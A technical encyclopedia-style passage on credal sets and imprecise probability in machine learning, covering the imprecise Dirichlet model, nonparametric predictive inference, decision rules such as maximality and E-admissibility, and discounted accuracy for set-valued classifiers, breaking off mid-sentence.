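# Credal and imprecise probabilistic models in machine learning

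## Predicting with a set of probability distributions

Given an input such as a medical image, a classifier usually outputs one probability distribution over the possible classes. A credal model outputs a set of distributions and treats each as a candidate for the true one. The set is smaller when there is more training data, so its size shows users how far to trust any single probability taken from it. The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probability, a branch of statistics and philosophy that does not assume evidence always determines exactly one probability for an event. Machine learning researchers adopted it because they want systems that can abstain or ask for help on inputs unlike those in the training data. The main alternatives, Bayesian methods and ensembles of neural networks, represent the same kind of uncertainty with different mathematics.

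### Two coins

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and a second coin has never been tossed. A forecaster who must give a single probability of heads on the next toss will say 1/2 for both coins, for the first because of its record and for the second because nothing favours either side.

The standard Bayesian calculation ends in the same place. It starts from a prior distribution over the coin's bias $\alpha$ (its chance of landing heads), updates that distribution on the observed tosses, and predicts with the average of $\alpha$ under the result. This is Bayesian model averaging. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out, the average is 1/2 when every bias is equally probable,

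$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and also 1/2 when the whole probability sits on $\alpha = 1/2$. A thousand tosses turn the flat prior into a peak with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the prediction does not move. They quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called ignorance of the chances and knowledge that they are equal "two quite different states of knowledge."

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the true distribution were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which distribution is the true one, and more information can in principle reduce it. The uncertainty about the first coin is almost entirely aleatoric, while the second coin adds a large epistemic part. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also give a purely epistemic example, which is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who doesn't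 know Swahili may find the two answers equally likely, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

The kind of uncertainty matters once the forecaster can decline to bet, wait or collect data. Ten more tosses, for example, would teach the forecaster a lot about the second coin but almost nothing about the first. The distinction may not matter to someone who must bet on the next toss now, and Bayesians often defend using a single probability on that ground.

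The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. Two classes may overlap when a classifier uses one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it also uses a second, so the uncertainty was irreducible only with the first feature alone. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the split a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

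Bayesians can also reply that their model distinguishes the two coins by how much their probabilities change with new evidence, even though its current predictions for them are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses this reply under the name of resiliency. If the next toss of each coin comes up heads, the probability of another head rises to 0.5005 for the first coin and to 0.667 for the second, starting from the flat prior. The encyclopedia accepts this but adds that resiliency gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin, a preference many people have and consider sensible. Both bets still have the same expected payoff.

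### Credal sets, lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of them candidates for the true one. Convex means that whenever $p$ and $q$ belong to the set, so does every weighted average $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary. The lower probability of an event $S$ is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set $K$ gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

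$$\underline{P}(S) = \min_{p \in K} p(S), \qquad \overline{P}(S) = \max_{p \in K} p(S) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } S).$$

With only two outcomes, such as heads and tails, a credal set is an interval of values for the probability of heads. For the first coin, this interval is narrow and around 0.5, and it shrinks to the single point 0.5 if the coin is known to be fair. For the second coin, about which nothing is known, the interval is [0, 1].

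A set of probability distributions can express ignorance without adding information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the problem with single distributions using a cube whose edge is known only to be between 1 and 2 metres long. A uniform distribution over lengths gives probability 0.5 to an edge below 1.5 metres. The cube's volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres, and a uniform distribution over volumes gives the same event probability 0.34. The two distributions disagree even though both are meant to represent the same ignorance about the cube's size. The set of all distributions over the possible cubes gives the event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, whichever quantity is used to describe the cube.

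However, a credal set can be too large to learn from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman relate an objection by Lassiter that a set containing every prior includes some so extreme that the data barely change them, so updating each member leaves essentially the original set. To learn anything, the modeller has to exclude some priors at the start, and the size of the updated set then reflects that choice as well as the data.

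The width of an interval, $\overline{P}(S) - \underline{P}(S)$, is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues this with the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom testifies that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The interval is wide in this case because the evidence conflicts.

Convexity, the requirement that every weighted average of two candidate distributions also be a candidate, needs its own justification. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a weighted average is a potential resolution of the conflict between two distributions, and that someone who suspends judgement should not rule out potential resolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds his argument for this less than clear. A known drawback of convexity is that two events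 can be independent under both candidates but not under their average. Let $p$ give two independent events probability 1/3 each and let $q$ give them 2/3 each, again independently. Their equal average gives each event probability 1/2 and gives both together 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. Machine learning uses convex sets mostly for convenience. If a convex set has finitely many corners, the lower and upper probabilities of any event occur at those corners, so a computer need only check them.

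Levi developed his theory of credal sets from 1974 on, most fully in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) extended earlier results into a full theory of statistics and did much to give the field its name. A regular conference series, ISIPTA, followed in 1999. Marco Zaffalon brought credal sets into machine learning in 2002 with the naive credal classifier, which uses them in place of the single probabilities in a simple Bayesian classifier. It was an early credal classifier, meaning one that computes with a credal set and can return a set-valued prediction, which names several classes when the evidence does not single one out. Credal methods for neural networks came much later. In Gillis and Trappenberg's timeline, credal deep ensembles appear in 2024, more than three decades after the first practical Bayesian treatment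 of neural networks and seven years after ordinary deep ensembles.

### The Bayesian alternative

By then researchers already had a way to represent epistemic uncertainty in neural networks. An ordinary network has one fixed vector of weights $w$ and turns an input $x$ into one distribution over classes. A Bayesian neural network puts a prior distribution on the weights and updates it on the training data $D$ to a posterior $p(w \mid D)$. Each weight vector still yields one predictive distribution for $x$, so the posterior over weights induces a probability distribution over predictive distributions, known as a second-order distribution. Bayesian model averaging then collapses it into a single prediction:

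$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically a Gaussian, and draws weight vectors from it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction several times, switching off random units each time. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, both methods tend to stay near one region of well-fitting weights and miss quite different weights that fit the data equally well, so they understate epistemic uncertainty.

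A deep ensemble is a cruder method, in which the user trains several networks from different random starts and averages their outputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five networks. Each one trains on the whole dataset, and the networks differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. The paper also tested giving each network its own random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and performance got worse.

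Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered them as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They argued that Bayesian model averaging assumes one model in the class is true and gradually selects it as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true. Later work interpreted ensembles as a rough form of Bayesian model averaging that happens to reach several distinct solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg regard deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but caution that their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated (that is, once their stated probabilities match observed frequencies). An ensemble of five networks also requires five times as much computation as a single network.

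A method's output matters more than its name when comparing it with credal sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, observe that in practice Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles both produce a short list of equally weighted predictive distributions. A credal set can start from the same list. Averaging the predictions loses the epistemic uncertainty, as in the coin example, but the list retains it. A fair comparison is therefore between a credal set and the second-order distribution, not its average.

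### Three networks and three classes

Suppose that three networks classify one input into class A, B or C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Network 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Average (rounded) | 0.527 | 0.307 | 0.167 |
| Smallest value | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Largest value | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A deep ensemble predicts the average of the three rows, which makes A the most probable class. Its second-order distribution puts weight 1/3 on each row.

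The hull credal set contains all weighted averages of the three distributions. In the plane of all distributions over three classes, it is a triangle with the networks' outputs at its corners. The interval credal set contains every distribution whose class probabilities lie within given bounds, here A in [0.38, 0.70], B in [0.20, 0.40] and C in [0.10, 0.30]. Wang and colleagues use interval credal sets, taking the smallest and largest predicted probability for each class as the bounds.

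The interval set is larger than the hull. It contains (0.38, 0.40, 0.22), which satisfies all three bounds and sums to 1, but the hull does not contain this point. The other two networks give A more than 0.38, so a weighted average can equal 0.38 for A only if all the weight is on network 3, which gives B 0.32 rather than 0.40. The interval set is a pentagon whose corners are the three networks' outputs, (0.38, 0.40, 0.22) and (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). Its area is 1.84 times that of the triangular hull.

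A is the most probable class under every distribution in the hull, but the extra area of the interval set includes (0.38, 0.40, 0.22), under which B is more probable than A. A decision rule that discards a class only when it is less probable than another under every distribution in the set would keep only A with the hull, but would also keep B with the interval set, even though no network gave B the highest probability.

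Lower and upper probabilities do not reveal this difference. For an interval credal set with lower bounds $l_k$ and upper bounds $u_k$, each of which some member attains, the lower probability of a group of classes $S$ is

$$\underline{P}(S) = \max\Big(\sum_{k \in S} l_k,\; 1 - \sum_{k \notin S} u_k\Big).$$

For "B or C" this gives a lower probability of max(0.20 + 0.10, 1 − 0.70) = 0.30. The upper probability is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, less than the 0.70 obtained by adding the upper bounds of B and C, because A's probability is at least 0.38. The hull yields the same 0.30 and 0.62. With three classes, the two sets agree on the lower and upper probability of every event, but they disagree on whether B can be more probable than A. Separate bounds on A and B cannot settle this, because it requires comparing their probabilities within the same distribution.

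Unlike a second-order distribution, a credal set records only which distributions are candidates, not how many networks output each one. If a fourth network repeats the output of network 2, the average moves to (0.52, 0.33, 0.15), but both credal sets stay the same. If the fourth network instead outputs (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), the average for A falls from 0.527 to 0.42, while the lower probability of A drops from 0.38 to 0.10. A single outlying network can therefore greatly enlarge a credal set, and adding more networks can never shrink a set built this way. Neither construction guarantees that the set contains the true distribution, because all three networks may be wrong in the same direction.

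### How researchers compare the representations

Testing a measure of epistemic uncertainty directly would require knowing the correct amount of uncertainty for each input. Wang and colleagues note that this ground truth is unavailable, so researchers test whether the measure is useful for something else. They mostly use two tasks, and for both they first reduce the credal set or second-order distribution to one uncertainty score per input.

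In selective prediction, a model abstains on the most uncertain inputs and is evaluated on the rest. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share rejected, with the inputs that have the highest uncertainty scores rejected first. If a model classifies eight of ten inputs correctly and the two errors have the highest scores, rejecting two inputs raises accuracy from 0.8 to 1, whereas rejecting two at random leaves it at 0.8 on average. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarizes performance in one number, and higher is better. An accurate classifier leaves little room for improvement, so on easy datasets quite different uncertainty measures can have nearly the same area.

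Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses the score to tell unfamiliar inputs from inputs like the training data. Wang and colleagues, for instance, train networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and mix its test images with pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The usual measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

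Both tests measure epistemic uncertainty only indirectly. A classifier also makes mistakes on inputs whose true distribution is close to even between two classes, so a score that tracks only aleatoric uncertainty can do well at selective prediction. OOD detection is a more direct test, but a score that separates photographs from house numbers may still be a poor measure of how far additional data would reduce uncertainty about an unusual photograph. Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would leave AUARC and AUROC unchanged. Neither can therefore show whether an interval such as [0.38, 0.70] for class A is too wide, too narrow or about right.

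## Learning probability intervals from counts: the imprecise Dirichlet model

Counts are the simplest data from which a program can learn a credal set. Suppose a forecaster draws ten marbles from a bag without knowing which colours it holds, returning each marble after drawing it, and three are blue. What is the probability that the next marble is blue? Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, answered such questions with the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM), which gives an interval that starts at [0, 1] and narrows with every draw.

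### Prior knowledge as imaginary draws

The IDM builds on a standard Bayesian model. Let $\theta_j$ be the unknown proportion of colour $j$ in the bag, and let $n_j$ be the number of times it came up in $n$ draws. The usual prior over the proportions is a Dirichlet distribution, with density proportional to $\prod_j \theta_j^{s t_j - 1}$. The number $s > 0$ is the total weight of the prior, and the fractions $t_j$, which are positive and sum to 1, divide that weight among the colours. The probability of the observed draws is proportional to $\prod_j \theta_j^{n_j}$, so multiplying it by the prior density gives another Dirichlet distribution, with $n_j + s t_j$ in place of $s t_j$. The prior therefore acts like $s$ imaginary draws, of which $s t_j$ had colour $j$. Statisticians call the numbers $s t_j$ pseudo-counts, and they need not be whole.

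The probability that the next marble has colour $j$ is the average of $\theta_j$ under the updated distribution:

$$P(j) = \frac{n_j + s t_j}{n + s} = \frac{n}{n+s}\cdot\frac{n_j}{n} + \frac{s}{n+s}\cdot t_j .$$

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior guess. When $n = s$, the two count equally.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the bag still has to choose the fractions $t_j$, and the obvious choice is to make them equal. Laplace's rule does this by adding one imaginary draw per colour. If three of ten draws are blue and the categories are "blue" and "other", the rule gives blue a probability of 4/12, or 0.33. With ten possible colours listed, the probability falls to 4/20, or 0.20. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, reviews the usual candidates for an uninformative prior and finds that all but one depend on the list of categories in this way.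 The exception is Haldane's prior, which has $s = 0$ and gives blue a probability of 1 if the only marble drawn so far is blue.

### Every prior of the same weight

Walley's step was to fix $s$ and use every possible division of it at once. The model updates each of these priors on the data and reports the lowest and highest predictions. Since the prediction for colour $j$ rises with $t_j$, the extremes come from letting $t_j$ go to 0 and to 1:

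$$\underline{P}(j) = \frac{n_j}{n+s}, \qquad \overline{P}(j) = \frac{n_j + s}{n+s}.$$

The lower probability assumes that none of the imaginary draws were of colour $j$, and the upper probability assumes that all of them were. Fixing $s$ also excludes the stubborn priors in Lassiter's objection.

For three blue marbles in ten draws, the probability interval for blue is [3/11, 4/11], or [0.273, 0.364], with $s = 1$ and [3/12, 5/12], or [0.25, 0.417], with $s = 2$. For the two coins of the previous section, the probability interval for heads with $s = 1$ is [0.4995, 0.5005] for the well-tested coin and [0, 1] for the untossed one.

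The interval's width, the upper bound minus the lower, is $s/(n+s)$, which does not depend on $n_j$. After ten draws with $s = 1$, the width is 0.091 for every colour, whether it came up three times, ten times or never. In an example from *Classification with Imprecise Probability* (de Campos, Antonucci and Corani, 2010), 43 blue marbles in 100 draws give an interval of width 1/101.

If the other seven marbles were five green and two red, then with $s = 1$ the resulting credal set is a triangle whose corners for (blue, green, red) are (4, 5, 2)/11, (3, 6, 2)/11 and (3, 5, 3)/11. The interval credal set and the hull credal set coincide in this case. The three lower bounds add up to 10/11, so any distribution that respects them has only 1/11 of probability to divide among the colours. It therefore cannot break an upper bound and must be a weighted average of the corners. The three networks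 of the previous section produced intervals of width 0.32, 0.20 and 0.20, which no set of counts could produce under the IDM, because the IDM gives every class an interval of the same width.

These intervals show how much the prediction depends on the choice of prior. They don't include the uncertainty about $\theta_j$ itself, which remains in the spread of each updated Dirichlet distribution, so they are far too narrow to serve as confidence intervals for the bag's true proportions. If half the marbles are blue, ten draws with $s = 1$ produce an interval containing 0.5 only when exactly five are blue, which happens 25% of the time. With 100 draws, the interval contains 0.5 only 8% of the time. Coverage falls because the width shrinks like $1/n$, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

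The bounds on the probability of a hypothesis about $\theta_j$ can therefore stay far apart even after a lot of data. Bernard takes an event that has not occurred in 100 trials and asks whether its true chance exceeds 0.001. With $s = 1$, the probability that it does lies between 0 and 0.905, while the probability that the event occurs on the next trial lies between 0 and 0.0099.

### Why the list of categories does not matter

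Walley argued that someone who knows nothing about the bag cannot list the possible outcomes. He concluded that inferences should not depend on the sample space, meaning the set of categories the forecaster uses to describe the draws. Bernard calls this the representation invariance principle.

The IDM satisfies representation invariance because merging categories in a Dirichlet distribution gives another Dirichlet distribution. Merging green and red adds their counts and their pseudo-counts, and leaves the total weight at $s$. The merged category's share of that weight can still be anything from 0 to $s$, so the formulas for the bounds apply unchanged. Splitting a category works the same way in reverse. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) repeats one of Walley's examples, in which one marble out of three is "red or yellow". The interval for "red or yellow" on the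 next draw is $[1/(3+s), (1+s)/(3+s)]$ whether the forecaster uses two categories, three or five.

Bernard showed that the IDM interval for $s = 1$ can also be obtained from Perks's prior, which divides a single imaginary draw equally among $K$ categories. Suppose that $J$ of these categories count as blue (navy, turquoise and so on). The probability of blue is then $(n_j + J/K)/(n+1)$. Depending on how finely the colours are divided, $J/K$ can be anything between 0 and 1, and the resulting probabilities fill exactly the IDM interval. Laplace's rule is much more sensitive to the choice of categories, and its answers fill the whole of [0, 1] whatever the data.

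The invariance principle helps only when the proportions are free to take any values. In *A New Method for Multinomial Inference Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Lawrence, Murph and colleagues (2024) tested the IDM on a classic genetics problem in which one unknown number $\phi$ fixes the probabilities of all four categories. Restricting the IDM's priors to this case left a set that was no longer uninformative about $\phi$ and favoured larger values. Their own method, which assigns probability to sets of outcomes, satisfies the same principle. It matched the IDM in an unconstrained three-category problem but gave a narrower range in the genetics problem.

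### Choosing s

The interval's width starts at 1 and equals $s/(n+s)$ after $n$ draws, so $s$ is the number of draws needed to halve the initial width. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes halving after one observation as a frequent choice in models of prior ignorance, which for the IDM means $s = 1$. As $s$ approaches 0, the model approaches Haldane's prior, and the interval after one marble shrinks towards a single point at 0 or 1. As $s$ grows without limit, the interval after any fixed number of draws approaches [0, 1], so the model learns nothing from them.

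Walley suggested setting $s$ to 1 or 2. The case for 1 rests partly on a 1964 result by A. R. Thatcher, which Bernard recounts. Thatcher compared frequentist confidence limits for the number of future successes with Bayesian limits. The upper limits agree only if the prior consists of one imaginary success, and the lower limits agree only if it consists of one imaginary failure. No single prior makes both pairs of limits agree, but these two priors are the extremes of the IDM with $s = 1$.

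The argument for $s = 2$ is that the set should include other priors that reasonable people use, such as Laplace's rule for two categories, which has a total weight of 2. Bernard shows that, when the categories are numbers and the goal is to estimate their mean, only $s \geq 2$ includes a uniform prior on that mean. Including Laplace's rule for $K$ categories would require $s \geq K$, which would make the answer depend on the list of categories again. Bernard considered the choice of $s$ unsettled and listed finding a principle that would cap it as an open problem. A user can report both intervals, since the interval for $s = 2$ always contains the interval for $s = 1$.

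### Objections

A colour that has not yet appeared has a lower probability of zero, however many draws have been made. This seems right for the bag, because the colour may not be in it. The zero is a problem when a later calculation multiplies many such bounds together, as some classifiers do, because one unseen combination then makes the product zero, whatever the other evidence for a class. De Campos and colleagues describe a remedy that moves the priors part of the way towards the uniform prior, but it loses representation invariance.

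The upper bound for an unseen event can also fall too quickly. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) studied a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, none of which involved three components at once. Engineers had set a prior upper bound of 0.015 on the share of triple failures. With $s = 2$, the data lowered this bound to below 0.001, which Troffaes, Walter and Kelly considered far too fast for a rare and dangerous event. The bound fell so low because a small $s$ was combined with prior bounds that were already tight. Walley's model, which uses the full set of priors, would have given an upper bound of 2/38, or 0.053.

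To address this, they let $s$ range over an interval and ask engineers for its ends. The upper end is the number of single-component failures that would persuade the engineers to halve their upper probability of a multiple failure. The lower end is the number of multiple failures that would persuade them to halve their lower probability of a single-component failure. With a range from 1 to 10, the upper bound for triple failures becomes 0.0033. This procedure is also the best available reply to the complaint that somebody has to set the learning rate by hand. Somebody still does, but the procedure at least ties the number to a judgement that an engineer can make, and every Bayesian prior also has a weight (Laplace's rule implicitly sets it to $K$).

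Another criticism is that the interval's width does not reflect disagreement within the data. Five blue marbles followed by five red ones give the same interval as five of each in mixed order, although the first sequence suggests that somebody swapped the bag. Like the ordinary Bayesian calculation, the IDM assumes that order carries no information. That assumption is worth checking before using either method, because the interval is the same whether or not it holds.

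A range for $s$ does help when the data disagree with the prior. Suppose a forecaster expects 40% to 60% of marbles to be blue and lets $s$ run from 1 to 10. Five blue marbles in ten draws give an interval of [0.45, 0.55] for the probability that the next marble is blue, while no blue marbles in ten draws give [0.04, 0.30]. The second interval is more than twice as wide, with the same amount of data, because a large $s$ now moves the prediction much further from the observed frequency than a small $s$ does.

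The most damaging problem is imperfect observation. If the model allows even a tiny chance of misreading a colour, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 however many marbles the forecaster sees. Some priors in the set put almost all their probability on a bag with practically no blue marbles. Accurate observation of three blue marbles rules out such a bag, but if all three could be misreadings, those priors still give blue a probability near 0. Priors at the other extreme keep the upper bound at 1 in the same way. Keeping every $t_j$ away from 0 and 1 restores learning, but the model again loses invariance.

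### Nonparametric predictive inference

Coolen and Augustin developed nonparametric predictive inference (NPI), an alternative that has no prior and no $s$. NPI represents the bag as a wheel with a spinning arrow. Each colour occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size on the wheel. The $n$ past draws are lines from the centre to the rim that cut the wheel into $n$ equal slices, and the next draw is equally likely to land in any slice.

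With three blue marbles in ten draws, the three blue lines are next to each other. The two slices between them must be blue, so the lower probability is 2/10. The slice on each side, between a blue line and the nearest line of another colour, may or may not be blue, so the upper probability is 4/10. In general the bounds are $(n_j - 1)/n$ and $(n_j + 1)/n$, cut off at 0 and 1.

| Ten draws so far | Next draw | IDM, s = 1 | IDM, s = 2 | NPI |
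|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue, 5 green, 2 red | blue | [0.273, 0.364] | [0.25, 0.417] | [0.2, 0.4] |
| all blue | any new colour | [0, 0.091] | [0, 0.167] | [0, 0.1] |
| ten different colours | any new colour | [0, 0.091] | [0, 0.167] | [0, 1] |

The last two rows illustrate an objection that commentators raised to Walley's model. The IDM gives a new colour the same interval after ten draws of ten different colours as after ten blue marbles, although only the first result suggests that more new colours will appear. Commentators also objected to how fast the model learns from one marble. After a single draw, its lower probability that the second marble matches the first is $1/(1+s)$, which is a half or a third for the usual values of $s$. Under NPI, the lower probability of a colour stays at zero until that colour has come up twice.

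A drawback of NPI is that its intervals depend on the categories used to record the data. Suppose that four draws give one red, one yellow, one blue and one white marble. If the forecaster records all four colours, the interval for "red or yellow" is [0, 1]. If the forecaster records only that two marbles were "red or yellow" and two were not, the interval is [1/4, 3/4]. The IDM with $s = 1$ gives [2/5, 3/5] either way. Coolen and Augustin defend the difference by arguing that a more detailed record leaves less information about each category, so it should take more data to reach the same precision. A separate version of NPI applies when there are only two possible outcomes, such as success and failure. The bounds that Ghonem (2025) gives for this version in *Contributions to Nonparametric Predictive Inference* are identical to those of the IDM with $s = 1$.

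Coolen and Augustin accept that some readers will find their intervals too cautious, and that the IDM can do more. The IDM can be used to draw inferences about the proportions themselves and can incorporate prior knowledge, while NPI only predicts future draws. NPI is attractive for machine learning partly because it has no parameters to tune. Ghonem cites earlier experiments in which decision trees built with the IDM depended heavily on $s$. NPI replaces the prior with the assumption that each colour occupies a single segment. Without that assumption, the NPI bounds would be 0 and 1 for every uncertain event.

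## Choosing a prediction from a credal set and scoring it

Predicting a class from a credal set requires a decision rule. Under 0/1 loss, a wrong class has a loss of 1 and the right class has a loss of 0. With a single distribution, the expected loss of predicting a class is therefore one minus its probability, so the best prediction is the most probable class. In a credal set, the most probable class may differ from one distribution to another. Statisticians have proposed several rules for this case, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the main ones.

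### Four decision rules

Interval dominance discards a class if its upper probability is below the lower probability of some other class. In the example with three networks, A's lower probability is 0.38, so the rule discards C, whose upper probability is 0.30, and keeps B, whose upper probability is 0.40. The rule uses only the bounds, which are the same for the hull credal set and the interval credal set, so it returns A and B for both.

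Maximality, already applied to the three networks in the first section, compares two classes within the same distribution. It discards class $k$ if some class $j$ is more probable under every member of the credal set $K$:

$$\min_{p \in K}\,[\,p(j) - p(k)\,] > 0.$$

Hüllermeier and Waegeman define the output of a credal classifier this way. The rule discards B with the hull, where A leads B by at least 0.06, but keeps B with the interval set, where A can trail B by 0.02. It discards C with both sets because A always leads C by at least 0.08.

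E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps a class if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest probability, alone or in a tie. It returns A for the hull and both A and B for the interval set.

Gamma-maximin picks the class with the highest lower probability, which is the best choice against an opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. For both sets, the lower probabilities are 0.38, 0.20 and 0.10, so the rule picks A. It returns several classes only when they tie, as all classes do if the credal set contains every distribution.

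| Rule | Hull credal set | Interval credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | A, B | A, B |
| Maximality | A | A, B |
| E-admissibility | A | A, B |
| Gamma-maximin | A | A |

The same three networks therefore give one class or two, depending on the shape of the set drawn around their outputs. A developer who stores only each class's lower and upper probability has chosen the interval set, perhaps without noticing, and will get more two-class answers than the outputs require.

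### Where the rules disagree

Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options but can differ when there are three. Suppose one network assigns classes A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), another assigns them (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the credal set is the convex hull of the two outputs. Maximality keeps B, because the second network makes it more probable than A and the first makes it more probable than C. E-admissibility drops B, because under every weighted average of the two outputs either A or C has a probability of at least 0.35. Gamma-maximin selects B because its lower probability of 0.3 is the highest of the three, even though no distribution in the set ranks B first.

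A good argument against B is that tossing a coin between A and C gives the right answer with probability 0.35 under every distribution in the set, while B is right with probability 0.30. Troffaes makes the same argument with bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One of his bets pays 2.35 whichever side comes up. Gamma-maximin selects it and maximality keeps it, but choosing randomly between two of the other bets has an expected payoff of 2.4 whatever the chance of heads. No such mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution, which Troffaes counts in favour of E-admissibility. The argument is weaker when the user cannot randomise, as in most medical decisions.

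In general, every E-admissible option survives maximality, and every option that survives maximality survives interval dominance. These three rules also respond to information in a sensible way, in that shrinking the credal set never adds an option. Gamma-maximin lacks this property, and its answer A conceals whether the credal set was a point or a large polygon. It suits a system that must act and wants protection against the worst case. (A different form of caution, based on the average of the largest losses, matters most where some errors cost far more than others.)

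### Computing costs

Troffaes measures how much computation each decision rule needs by counting linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. For $n$ options, interval dominance takes $2n$, one for each lower and upper expected gain. Maximality takes $n^2 - n$, one for each ordered pair of options. E-admissibility takes only $n$, but each has $n$ extra constraints. Gamma-maximin takes $n$, one for each lower expected gain. With 1,000 classes, maximality requires 999,000 programs and interval dominance 2,000, so it makes sense to run interval dominance first and apply a stricter rule to the options that remain. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a similar shortcut for E-admissibility, testing only the options that maximality has kept.

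Classification often takes less computation than these counts suggest. An interval credal set comes with its bounds, so interval dominance and Gamma-maximin need no optimisation. When the credal set is the convex hull of several networks' outputs, maximality can be checked from those outputs alone, because the smallest lead of one class over another always occurs at a corner. E-admissibility is harder to check, since a class can come first under a weighted average without coming first in any network. Nguyen's lecture slides, *Uncertainty reasoning and machine learning*, give the example of an ensemble in which half the members output (0.6, 0.4, 0) and half output (0, 0.4, 0.6). Their average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which puts the middle class first.

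The computation becomes impractical when each option is a combination of labels. A program that can attach any of 20 tags to a photograph has about a million possible answers, and applying maximality directly would mean comparing about a trillion pairs. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, recommend maximality as a reasonable approximation to E-admissibility in such problems. For a loss that counts wrong tags, their method applies maximality in time almost proportional to the number of possible answers.

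### Sets of classes and abstention

A classifier with a reject option either names one class or declines to answer. *Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (2020) treats this as a special case of set-valued prediction, in which the only sets allowed are the single classes and the full set of classes. In the three-network example, answering "A or B" gives more information than abstaining because it rules out C. If A and B are infections that respond to the same drug and C does not respond to it, a doctor can act on the answer. When there are only two classes, naming both is the same as abstaining.

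With two classes, a credal classifier returns both when its model cannot determine which is more probable, whereas some other classifiers abstain whenever their highest probability is low. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses. The imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 1$ gives heads a probability between 0.599 and 0.600, so all the set-valued rules predict heads, although they will be wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that requires a probability of at least 0.7 would abstain. A single-class prediction from a credal rule therefore does not imply that errors will be rare.

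### Discounted accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is not defined for a prediction such as "A or B". Discounted accuracy gives a set of $k$ classes a score of $1/k$ if it contains the truth and 0 if it does not. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. A bookmaker accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for each correct bet. A player who predicts "A or B" can choose between them at random. If the truth is one of the two, betting on each half the time wins 1/2 on average, whichever is true. Any other split wins less than 1/2 on average if the truth is the class with fewer bets, so 1/2 is the highest average the player can guarantee when the set contains the truth.

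Discounted accuracy gives a two-class answer the same expected score as a coin toss between the two classes. A precise classifier, which always names a single class, therefore beats a credal classifier if its choices within the credal classifier's sets are even slightly better than random. Zaffalon and colleagues thought that, of the reasonable scores, this was probably the least favourable to credal classifiers. They compared two physicians, one who always lists every possible disease and one who names a disease at random. Both have the same expected discounted accuracy, but most people would prefer the first, who admits to not knowing.

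Their explanation is risk aversion. The first physician earns the same small reward every time, while the second earns 1 occasionally and 0 otherwise. Someone who dislikes variation will prefer the first, and a concave function of the discounted accuracy $x$ expresses this preference. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, developed the idea into what is now the usual way of scoring credal classifiers. The two standard functions are

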